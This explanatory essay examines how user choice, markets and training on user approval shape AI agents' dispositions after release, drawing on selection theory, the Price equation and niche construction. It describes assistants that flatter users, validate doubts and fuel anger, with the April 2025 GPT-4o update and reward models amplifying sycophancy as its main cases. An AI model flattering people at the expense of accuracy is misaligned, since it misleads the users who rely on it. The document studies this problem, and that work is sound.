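# How users, markets and platforms shape AI agents after release

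## What a disposition is and who shapes it after release

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a business, such as answering questions, writing code, handling complaints and placing orders. The company that develops the model trains it to behave in certain ways before release. After release, other people help decide how it behaves. Users keep returning to some assistants and abandon others. Businesses choose among rival models and write their own instructions for the one they buy. Programmers copy and retrain models whose files they can download. Developers take all this into account when they decide which version to build on next. Biologists call it selection when some variants spread, others disappear and the survivors pass on their traits. Researchers disagree about how well that description fits AI agents and how much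 of the agents' behaviour it explains.

Suppose a developer wants a candid assistant that tells users when they are wrong. The developer tries out two versions, and users come back more often to the one that flatters them. If the developer keeps the version people use most, it will keep the flattering one, although nobody set out to build a flattering assistant. Who then decided how the assistant behaves, the developer who trained both versions or the users whose choices determined which one was kept?

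People seem to like sycophantic assistants, which tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or of the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 participants took a personal conflict, imagined or their own, to an adviser that either sided with them or did not. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted their source more, even though those answers left them surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants' stated likelihood of using the assistant again was 13% higher after sycophantic answers. They gave these ratings straight after the exchange, and their later use could differ. In the live-chat experiment, the non-sycophantic assistant was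 told to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whereas a candid assistant would sometimes have agreed with the user. The experiment with written scenarios is closer to the problem developers face, because its non-sycophantic replies matched the verdict of human readers, and the difference was 13% there too.

### Disposition, capability and single answers

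A disposition is a stable tendency of an AI agent to act in a certain way across situations. Flattering is one; refusing requests and cutting corners are others. Capability concerns what the agent is able to do at all. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form, using the word "propensity" for the tendency. In the standard model of test-taking, extra capability always helps:

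P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success arrives around that difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. An agent can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit L and an upper limit U and multiply two such curves. Apart from a scaling factor,

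P(success) = σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency. The result is a hill, high between the limits and low on either side. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15). A reckless agent takes the long shot, a timid one takes the $10, and both may be perfectly able to do the sum. In tests on six families of language models, a propensity estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone.

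One flattering answer does not establish a disposition to flatter. The reply may come from a habit, from an instruction the user cannot see, or from the fact that the user was right. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that different dispositions can produce the same outputs under the conditions sampled. It suggests temporarily pushing a system towards another response, then checking whether the old behaviour returns when the pushing stops. Asking the model about itself is a poor substitute for such tests. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on 2,300 short scenarios because the traits a model claims in a questionnaire may not match its behaviour. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) goes further, attributing most of a model's apparent profile to the way it is measured.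 Anyone who claims that users or markets have changed an agent's disposition therefore needs evidence of its behaviour in many situations, before and after the change.

### Where a disposition can change, and who decides

A model's disposition is first shaped in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The developer chooses the text, while the people who wrote it supply its manners and habits but have little say in how it is used.

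In post-training, the developer adjusts the model with worked examples, ratings and rewards. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* notes that developers deliberately cultivate dispositions at this stage and publish specifications of the values and personality they intend. Developers remain in charge, but where users or hired judges supply the ratings, those people's tastes already influence the model.

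A developer may have several candidate versions and release only one. Its staff choose based on test scores and sometimes A/B tests, in which two versions go to different users and the company compares their reactions.

The operator, the business or person who builds a product on a developer's model, makes the next decision. Operators write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that can change its behaviour a great deal. Cheng and colleagues made both their flattering and their disapproving chat assistants from OpenAI's GPT-4o by changing only these instructions. *EigenBench* (2025), a measure of how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, tested five models with each of five prompted personas, including "utilitarian", "taoist" and "corporate". The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying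 model for 21%. Those shares depend on how different the personas were, and the model would account for more of the variation across near-identical customer-service prompts. Still, some of the developer's influence persisted under every persona.

Memory comes later and affects individual copies of an agent. Some agents keep notes on a user or on past tasks and read them in later sessions. The developer or operator decides whether an agent has such a memory and what the memory may contain. The user and the agent then fill it, often without anyone reviewing the result.

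Almost anyone can copy an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are free to download, modify and redistribute. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, into family trees. One tree starts from a language model by IBM and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them descend directly from IBM's model, and only two of those eighteen have descendants of their own. Outside programmers made many of the derivatives and decided which branches continued.

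Retirement comes last. A developer can withdraw a version from its own service, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that users found too flattering. Operators can switch suppliers, and users can leave. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker has no practical way to recall every copy.

### Learning and selection

Some of these changes alter a single system's parameters, instructions or notes, which is learning in a broad sense. Selection can change how common each system is without altering any of them. For example, when users leave a candid assistant for a flattering one, the average conversation becomes more flattering even though neither assistant has learned anything.

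Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, draws the boundary between development and selection at the whole trained model. He treats parameter changes within a single training run as development, comparable to the growth of one organism. Selection acts on finished models and their lineages (lines of versions or copies that descend from one another) when people copy them, keep them, use them to train successors or abandon them.

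*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cleanly isolates the effect of selection. Twenty agents ran on the same unchanging model and differed only in their system prompts. They did arithmetic for pay, with no memory or feedback. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a profitable agent's. In a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds, though no individual agent improved.

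Outside the laboratory, learning and selection share inputs. A user's thumbs-up can become training data that alters a model, and it can also count in the comparison that decides which model the company ships. The distinction between the two processes matters to anyone trying to correct the result. If learning made an assistant flattering, the fault lies in what the developer rewarded. If selection is responsible, the assistant itself may be unchanged, and the difference is in how many people use it.

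### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin stressed that the principles don't depend on genes, since cultural inheritance would serve equally well. They don't depend on scarcity either: two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, AI agents can undergo selection without competing for the same customers, as long as some spread faster than others.

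Variation is the easiest condition to meet. Agents differ in weights, prompts, memories and tools, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) adds differences in goals and planning ability. The EigenBench result suggests that prompts alone would produce plenty of variation even if most products ran on a handful of models.

The fitness of an AI agent variant is how much people keep, copy or use it relative to its rivals. A fit variant is not necessarily a good one. Hendrycks, who argues more broadly that selection will favour selfish AI systems, observes that people may adopt a product because it appears useful, even if it isn't. Fitness also depends on whether we count users or descendants. A model may have many users but no descendants, or the reverse, and a trait that increases one may not affect the other.

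Heredity is the passing of traits from one version to the next, through weights, prompts, memory files or training data. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is the clearest example. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes it as a tree whose root is a pretrained model. Every other model has one parent and starts from that parent's parameters. Hendrycks points out that models inherit some traits even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse successful architectures and datasets.

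Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. Two siblings also tend to be more alike than a parent and its child, which would be unusual in asexual reproduction. They explain this by saying that changes between generations are fast and run in a common direction, because people who adapt a model tend to adapt it in similar ways. However, they measured licences, languages, tasks and documentation, and a shared licence doesn't indicate that two models share a behaviour such as flattery. Beyond resemblance, Lewontin's third principle requires that the offspring of widely copied models tend to be widely copied themselves.

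Dalla Riva considers such conditions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets. A model's success may depend on which rivals are present, users' demands may shift before selection has had time to work, and engineers may change their goals partway through. Selection can still occur under those circumstances, but its direction becomes hard to predict.

### The Price equation

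Selection and deliberate redesign can act on the same trait at once. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, separates them. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have the following meanings.

- z is a variant's score on some trait, and z̄ is the population's average score, in which common variants count for more. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next.
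- w is a variant's fitness and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if high scorers spread more than low scorers, negative if they spread less, and zero if the two have no linear relation.
- Δz is the difference between a variant's score and the average score of its own descendants. E(wΔz) averages that difference over the population, weighting each variant by its fitness.

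The covariance part is the effect of selection. The other part covers every other reason descendants differ from their ancestors. For AI agents, these reasons include retraining, rewritten prompts and the common drift that Laufer and colleagues found among adapted models.

Suppose two equally common assistants score 0.2 and 0.8 on agreeableness, for an average of 0.50. Users prefer the more agreeable one, so the assistants' fitnesses are 1 and 1.5, with an average of 1.25. The covariance of fitness and score is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0.70 − 1.25 × 0.50 = 0.075. Dividing this by the average fitness gives 0.06, so selection raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.56. The shares of use give the same result. The less agreeable assistant falls from 50% to 40% of use and the other rises to 60%, so the new average is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56.

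Now suppose the developer notices and retrains both assistants, lowering each score by 0.06. The second part of the equation is then −0.06, which cancels the first part and returns the mean to 0.50. A survey of average behaviour would show no change, even though the developer's correction and pressure from the deployment ecosystem (the users, operators, buyers, platforms, regulators and other AI systems that an agent meets once released) both had real effects. If the developer stops correcting and users' preferences stay the same, the next round takes the mean back up to about 0.56.

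The second part weights each change by fitness, so the effect of a correction also depends on which assistant the developer corrects. The agreeable assistant now has 60% of the use, so lowering it alone by 0.10 would have cancelled the same rise. An equal cut to the candid assistant would have removed only 0.04.

Critics of the equation have called it a tautology, and Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, true of any two populations whose members can be linked as ancestors and descendants. It cannot forecast change by itself, because it leaves out why one variant is fitter and whether that advantage will last. It can be used to account for a change afterwards, which requires knowing how widely people used each version, what each one descended from and how its behaviour changed. For commercial assistants, developers hold most of those records.

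## Niche construction: when organisms change what selects them

In the example of the two assistants, the agreeable one kept its advantage because users' preferences stayed the same. But people who talk to an assistant every day may come to expect different things from it, and their new expectations may favour different assistants. Biologists have studied similar loops, which they call niche construction, since the 1980s. Animals, plants and microbes change their surroundings and so change the selection that acts on them or their descendants.

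The beaver is the usual example. It fells trees and dams a stream, creating a pond. Webbed feet and a waterproof coat are more useful in a pond than beside a stream, so dam-building favours beavers that swim well. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, add that the dam changes selection on beavers' social behaviour and vulnerability to disease. The pond can outlast the beavers that made it, and later generations then live under selection that their ancestors set up.

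### Lewontin's coupled equations

In 1983 Lewontin, who had earlier set out the three conditions for selection, objected to the way biologists described adaptation. They treated the environment as a source of problems and organisms as the solutions, and overlooked how organisms alter the problems. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, give his formal version of the conventional view:

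dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O is the state of the organisms, such as the average thickness of their coats, and E is the state of the environment. The left-hand sides are the rates at which O and E change over time, and f and g stand for whatever rules govern those changes. Here the organisms respond to the environment, but the environment follows its own course, as the climate more or less does for a beaver. One could work out the whole history of E first and then calculate how the organisms evolved. Lewontin thought the following pair closer to nature:

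dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The only difference is the O in the lower equation. Because of it, nobody can work out the environment's history without also working out the organisms' history. Lewontin left f and g unspecified, so the equations can't be used to make predictions until someone specifies both functions.

The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. He also introduced the idea of ecological inheritance, the altered surroundings that later generations receive along with their inherited traits. Earthworms in temperate grassland, for example, can swallow up to 90 tons of soil per hectare in a year, and a worm hatching today lives in soil that many generations have already worked over. Odling-Smee and his co-authors point out that earthworms still have the kidneys of freshwater animals. The worms made the soil suit their bodies by tunnelling,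 secreting mucus and dragging leaves underground, so their bodies changed less than one would expect in an animal that moved onto land.

Odling-Smee and colleagues compare ecological inheritance to inheriting land or a house. The soil only has to last and doesn't need to be copied. An animal can also inherit altered surroundings at any time in its life, and from unrelated neighbours. The AI equivalent would be a new assistant whose first users formed their habits with another company's product.

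### Dairying and lactose tolerance

Niche construction can begin with learned behaviour as well as with genes. Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. The gene variants that allow adults to digest it are more common in populations with a long history of dairy farming. People learned from one another how to keep cattle, and the practice lasted for many generations. Because milk was always available, adults who could digest it had an advantage, and their variants spread. Analyses have established that dairying came before the variants spread. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) reports that biologists had long favoured the opposite order.

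Niche construction can also work through a longer chain of causes. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) describes yam farmers in West Africa who cut clearings in the rainforest. Water collected there, mosquitoes bred in it and malaria increased. Malaria favoured the sickle-cell variant, which protects people with one copy. The number of yam farmers would be a poor guide to the strength of this selection, because the amount of standing water also depends on rainfall, so the paper gives the altered part of the environment its own variable.

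### What the models of the 1990s found

In *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996), Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman turned Lewontin's scheme into a formal model with two genes. One gene influences how much an organism adds to a resource, such as topsoil. The other has two versions, and which is better depends on the amount of the resource. Their 1999 paper, *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, also let outside processes renew or deplete the resource. Their 2001 paper adapted both models to behaviour that children learn from their parents. Later work such as *Niche construction in quantitative traits* keeps the division between a trait that alters the surroundings and a trait that responds to them.

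In the simplest version, the amount of the resource, R, is the share of individuals who build, averaged over the last n generations. The resource favours A when R is above 0.5 and a when R is below 0.5. Suppose n is 25 and, for simplicity, everyone starts building at once. After twelve generations R is 12/25, or 0.48, so selection still favours a. In the thirteenth generation R reaches 0.52 and selection begins to favour A. This delay is the time lag. If everyone stops building much later, R takes thirteen generations to fall below 0.5, and A keeps spreading until then, an effect biologists call momentum.

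A lag can also prevent a population from responding at all. In a 1996 article, also called *Niche Construction*, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman noted that a population may lose a gene variant before its surroundings have changed enough to favour it. In some runs of the cultural model, variant A fell below one copy in ten million before selection began to favour it. A small population would probably have lost it by then.

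In the models, a variant can also take over when it would otherwise disappear. In one case from Laland and colleagues' 2001 paper, outside conditions favour A, giving individuals with two copies of A (AA) a fitness of 1.1 and those with two copies of a (aa) a fitness of 0.9. The resource adds 0.3 × R to the fitness of AA and 0.3 × (1 − R) to that of aa. If the population's behaviour leaves no resource (R = 0), aa rises to 1.2 and AA stays at 1.1, while individuals with one copy of each have a fitness of 1.0. Under these conditions, a will replace A if it starts with more than a third of the gene pool. With other values, the population's effect on the resource can preserve both versions when one would otherwise be lost, or eliminate one when both would otherwise persist.

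Culture usually shortens the lags. A learned behaviour can spread faster than a gene. A harmful gene can also survive for a long time in carriers with one copy, who aren't harmed by it, but a custom has no such carriers because people either practise it or don't. A bias in what children copy can even outweigh a custom's effect on survival. In one example, people who practised a custom had a fitness of 1.1 and the others 0.9, but the custom died out because only a quarter of the children of mixed couples adopted it.

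AI developers and operators can copy a prompt in seconds and replace a model within months, but an agent's surroundings, such as users' habits, company procedures and laws, may take longer to change. If so, a developer who removed a flattering assistant would still face users who had grown used to it.

These results show what feedback can do under stated rules, but there is less field evidence. Laland, Matthews and Feldman acknowledge that for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that building them affected the evolution of the builder or any other species. They consider the evidence better for some other cases, including experiments in which niche construction evolved rapidly in microbes.

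### Three kinds of niche construction

Odling-Smee and his co-authors described two ways an organism can construct its niche, by altering the place where it lives or by moving somewhere else. In *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, Aaby and Ramsey argue that this division is too narrow. Selection depends on how an organism's features fit the conditions around it, so an organism can alter selection by changing its features, the conditions, or the relation between them.

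- Constitutive niche construction changes the organism. The radio lengthens its antenna and picks up new stations. Some plants produce more chemical defences when they sense the vibrations of a caterpillar chewing, and so face less danger from caterpillars.
- Relational niche construction changes how the organism stands to others or to its surroundings. The radio rolls closer to the transmitter. Meerkats post sentries, which lets the rest of the group feed without constantly looking out for predators.
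- External niche construction changes the surroundings. A group of radios sets up a pirate station, or beavers build a dam.

AI agents could plausibly do all three. An agent changes itself when it rewrites its own notes, changes a relation when it gets a business to route every customer complaint through it, and changes its surroundings when it fills websites with text. But if self-modification counts, almost any learning is niche construction, and the term no longer separates a change in the agent from a change in what selects it. The previous section kept learning and selection apart because they call for different remedies. The relational and external kinds are the useful ones for maintaining that distinction, where "surroundings" includes the people and organisations an agent deals with.

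### Is this more than selection with feedback?

Richard Dawkins had already explained the beaver's dam as an extended phenotype, an effect of the beaver's genes that lies outside its body. Genes for good dams spread because good dams help the beavers that carry those genes. In 2004 he wrote, "Niche construction is a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith." As Aaby and Ramsey summarise his case, biologists have to simplify evolution to study it, and including this feedback may make it too complicated. The standard account already explains building behaviour that earlier selection produced.

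Dawkins's account covers less than niche construction theory. It deals with how a dam affects selection on the genes for building dams, but not on a beaver's other genes. It doesn't apply to dairying, since there is no gene for keeping cattle. Odling-Smee and colleagues also reply that earlier organisms had partly made the environment in which earlier selection took place. There is no point, back to the beginning of life, at which the environment acted alone.

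Scott-Phillips and colleagues wrote their paper as a debate between four sceptics and Laland. The sceptics agree that organisms change their surroundings and that this can matter a great deal. But they define evolution as change in the frequency of genes, and attribute it to four processes: natural selection, chance, mutation and migration. In their view, dairying changed people's diet much as a new climate might have done, and natural selection then caused the genetic change. They also deny that niche construction reliably benefits the organism doing it. For example, parasites that compete inside one host may exploit it so heavily that the host dies sooner. The sceptics ask for a prediction that standard theory cannot explain, and say that niche construction theorists have never made one.

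Laland conceded that biologists can study all of these cases with standard theory. But he argued that dairying differs from a change in the weather because people kept cattle after learning to from others, so the change had a consistent direction, and its size depended on how many people took part. He also thought niche construction theory had led researchers to ask better questions, including whether dairying came before the genes. The sceptics replied that the earlier hypothesis was wrong, but that standard theory explains the corrected history equally well.

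Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler (2017), in *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution*, place niche construction between selective breeding and other natural selection in how consistently it favours the same traits. A breeder applies the same criterion year after year, so the results are fairly predictable. Selection in the wild often changes direction, as it did several times for the beaks and body sizes of finches on one Galápagos island. A nest, for instance, steadily favours animals that defend and maintain it, whether the builder is a bird, a fish or a wasp. Laland and colleagues therefore expect selection to vary less where organisms control the relevant conditions. Biologists can test that expectation, but the results would not settle whether niche construction should be called an evolutionary process.

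Much of the dispute is about that label, which doesn't matter for AI agents. Even if we accept the sceptics' definition, we still need to know whether assistants change their users enough to affect which assistants spread. If they do, a developer who measures users' preferences once and treats them as fixed may predict the wrong outcome.

### A test for AI agents

Critics have complained that the standard definition of niche construction covers everything an organism does, since every action changes the world a little. AI agents raise the same difficulty. Laland, Matthews and Feldman narrow the definition with criteria taken from earlier work by Matthews and others. The organism must change its environment significantly, and the change must influence selection on some organism. Evolution by niche construction requires, in addition, that a population has actually responded. Odling-Smee and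 colleagues stress that altered selection must also last long enough to have an effect. For AI agents, these requirements can be combined into a three-part test:

1. The agent changes its surroundings.
2. The change lasts.
3. The change alters selection on the agent's own traits or on those of its successors.

An agent that books a restaurant table changes its surroundings, but the change is over by the next day and does not affect which agents people use. A temporary change can count as lasting if it is continually renewed. Spiders' webs rarely survive for long, but a spider almost always has one because it keeps rebuilding. Similarly, an assistant's influence on a user's mood could wear off overnight and still count if the assistant renewed it every morning.

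A change in selection is harder to establish. Suppose assistants of every kind make people more comfortable with AI, and the use of both candid and flattering assistants doubles. The change may last for years, but the two kinds keep the same relative fitness, so their shares stay the same. To alter selection, the change must help one variant more than another. For example, people who have spent months with a flattering assistant might rate a candid one lower than they would have before. To show this, researchers would have to compare how the same assistants fare with these users and with similar users who haven't had that exposure. To show that a lineage had evolved in response, they would also need records of which versions people kept or copied.

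### When fitness depends on what is common

Lewontin's equations become a working model once someone supplies the two rules. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, do so with a pair of landscapes:

dP/dt = μ ∂φ_P/∂P

dE/dt = λ ∂φ_E/∂E

P is a trait, E is an environmental condition, and μ and λ set how fast each changes. The height of the landscape φ_P is fitness. The landscape φ_E is highest at the environmental conditions that the organisms tend to produce. P moves uphill on φ_P and E moves uphill on φ_E, but each slope depends on both P and E, so a change in one changes which direction is uphill for the other.

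One of their examples concerns bacteria that break down a toxin. P runs from 0 (no breakdown) to 1 (full breakdown) and E from 0 (most toxic) to 1 (clean). With the values Tanaka and colleagues use, fitness is

φ_P = 2(1 − 0.2P)(1 − 0.5(1 − E)(1 − P))

In the most toxic surroundings, bacteria that fully break down the toxin have a fitness of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for those that do nothing. In clean surroundings, the first group still has a fitness of 1.6, but the second has 2.0 because it avoids the burden of breaking down the toxin. By cleaning up, the bacteria remove their own advantage, and the population moves towards weaker, less burdensome breakdown.

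Game theorists have also studied such loops. In an ordinary evolutionary game, a strategy's success depends on what the other players do, but the payoff table is fixed. Weitz and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, let the payoffs depend on the state of a shared resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. If defecting has the higher payoff when the resource is plentiful and cooperating has the higher payoff when it is scarce, the population can swing between cooperation and defection, and the resource swings with it.

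### A worked example with flattery

The same approach works for the two kinds of assistant. Let x be the share of assistants that flatter and t the share of demand that rewards flattery. The figures are invented. Fitness is

- 1 + 0.5t for flattering assistants
- 1 + 0.5(1 − t) for candid assistants

Each type's share in the next round equals its current share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness so that the shares add up to one.

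Suppose first that assistants have no effect on taste, so t stays at 0.4. Flattering assistants then have a fitness of 1.2 and candid ones 1.3, so flattery slowly dies out from any mixed starting point. If 70% of assistants flatter at the start, 32% still do after 20 rounds.

If taste now follows exposure, t moves 30% of the way towards x, the current share of flattering assistants, each round, a change of 0.3(x − t). From the same start, x = 0.7 and t = 0.4, the share of flattering assistants falls slightly for two rounds because most demand still rewards candour. But users are getting used to flattery, and after two rounds t has reached 0.55. Flattery is then the fitter type, and it goes on to take over. If x starts at 0.4 instead, t drifts downwards and candour takes over. With t starting at 0.4, flattery takes over only if x starts above about 0.55.

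Users might also tire of whatever is common. If t moves 30% of the way towards 1 − x each round, praise and bluntness each lose appeal as they spread. Flattery falls from 70% to about 47%, then recovers and settles at 50%.

| How taste changes | Starting x | Starting t | x after 10 rounds | x after 20 rounds | Where x ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0 |
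| Follows exposure | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Follows exposure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Moves away from what is common | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Three of the rows start with the same assistants and the same users, but one ends with no flattery, one with only flattery, and one with an even mix. Surveying users at the start would not reveal which outcome will follow, since t is 0.4 in all three. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how taste responds to exposure. The outcomes also depend on changes in taste lasting from one round to the next. If users returned to t = 0.4 before every round, flattery would die out, as it does when taste is fixed.

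The model treats demand as a single number, but real users differ, and those who dislike flattery may sustain a few candid products even when most people prefer praise. It has only two types of assistant and no developer who retrains them, so it contains only the selection part of the Price equation. It omits the influence of friends, schools, news and regulation on what people want from an assistant. It also omits chance, which could eliminate a rare type that the equations would bring back. The model assumes the direction of the feedback, so experiments on how AI systems change people are needed to find out whether real users grow attached to flattery or tired of it.

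## How user approval enters training

In the worked example with flattery, users' tastes acted on assistants directly because whichever kind people preferred gained a larger share of use. In practice, users influence models through a company, which can observe what people do, such as clicking a thumbs-up, choosing one of two answers or coming back the next day, but not what they want. The company can use these reactions to train models, to choose which candidate version to release, or both.

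### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Staff first train a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

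Most answers never receive a reaction, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the reaction would be. Where people have compared pairs of answers, a common method gives each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is again the logistic curve, so two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time.

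Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a developer then trains a model to score well. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised form, training multiplies the probability of every possible answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the user holds a false belief, the probability that the model agrees with it changes by

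Cov(agreement, e^(βr)) / mean of e^(βr)

This has the same form as the selection term of the Price equation, with answers in place of assistants and e^(βr) in place of fitness. We can therefore describe training on approval either as learning by the whole model or as selection among the answers it might give.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and agreeing scores half a point more. Agreement rises to 41% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 4. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach about 7% with β = 4. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that is already confident of the facts changes little. They also warn against relying on average scores. If a few flattering answers score extremely well, strong optimisation can increase flattery even when corrections score higher on average.

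Optimisation amplifies bias already in the reward rather than creating it. When raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to favour those answers too. In computational experiments by Shapira and colleagues, rewards often favoured agreement, and gaps in reward shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

User approval can also affect the release decision. OpenAI gives a promising candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. This A/B test doesn't change the model's weights, so a flattering candidate could win even if it was never trained on thumbs ratings.

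### How one reward signal weakens another

A developer who combines several reward signals gives each a weight and adds the weighted scores. Suppose a company scores answers for accuracy alone, and a candid answer gets 0.8 while a flattering one gets 0.6. Training then favours the candid answer. The company adds a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with a weight of 0.2, on which the candid answer scores 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. The candid answer still leads, by 0.86 to 0.78. If the company adds a second signal with the same scores and weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.96 to 0.92, even though the accuracy signal has not changed. Either addition would have looked harmless if the company had tested it alone.

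Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested training on user approval with real users of the Meta AI chatbot. These users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and about one message in a thousand receives one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third, so helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to 64% and then 54%.

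The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the first version, hearts rose by 9.7% in the second and 28% in the third. Helpfulness scores fell in both, more so in the third. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in the two versions. The tone became more "positive and bubbly", and optimizing too strongly for hearts produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

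Users sent more hearts to the versions that Meta had trained to attract them, so this experiment shows both a user preference and a change in the model. The absolute numbers are small, however. If one message in a thousand normally gets a heart, a 28% increase means about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Hearts also cluster in a few kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the chatbot and personal writing. A small group of enthusiastic users thus provided the feedback that changed the tone for everyone assigned to those versions.

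Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This may be because people who already like a chatbot both send hearts and keep using it. The reward model also predicted how earlier models had done in A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten of them. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. The same prediction of user approval could shape a model's answers during training and help decide whether the model is released.

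### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI had already made several major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

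The offline tests, including those of behaviour, score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and their results generally looked good before launch. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Expert testers also tried the model by hand. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

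The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

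OpenAI's account doesn't include the reward weights or a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed to the flattery. The evidence about the release decision is firmer, since OpenAI says it shipped the model because of users' approval, despite testers' doubts. Users' effect on which model was released is therefore better documented than their effect on what the model learned in training.

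### The candidate called HH

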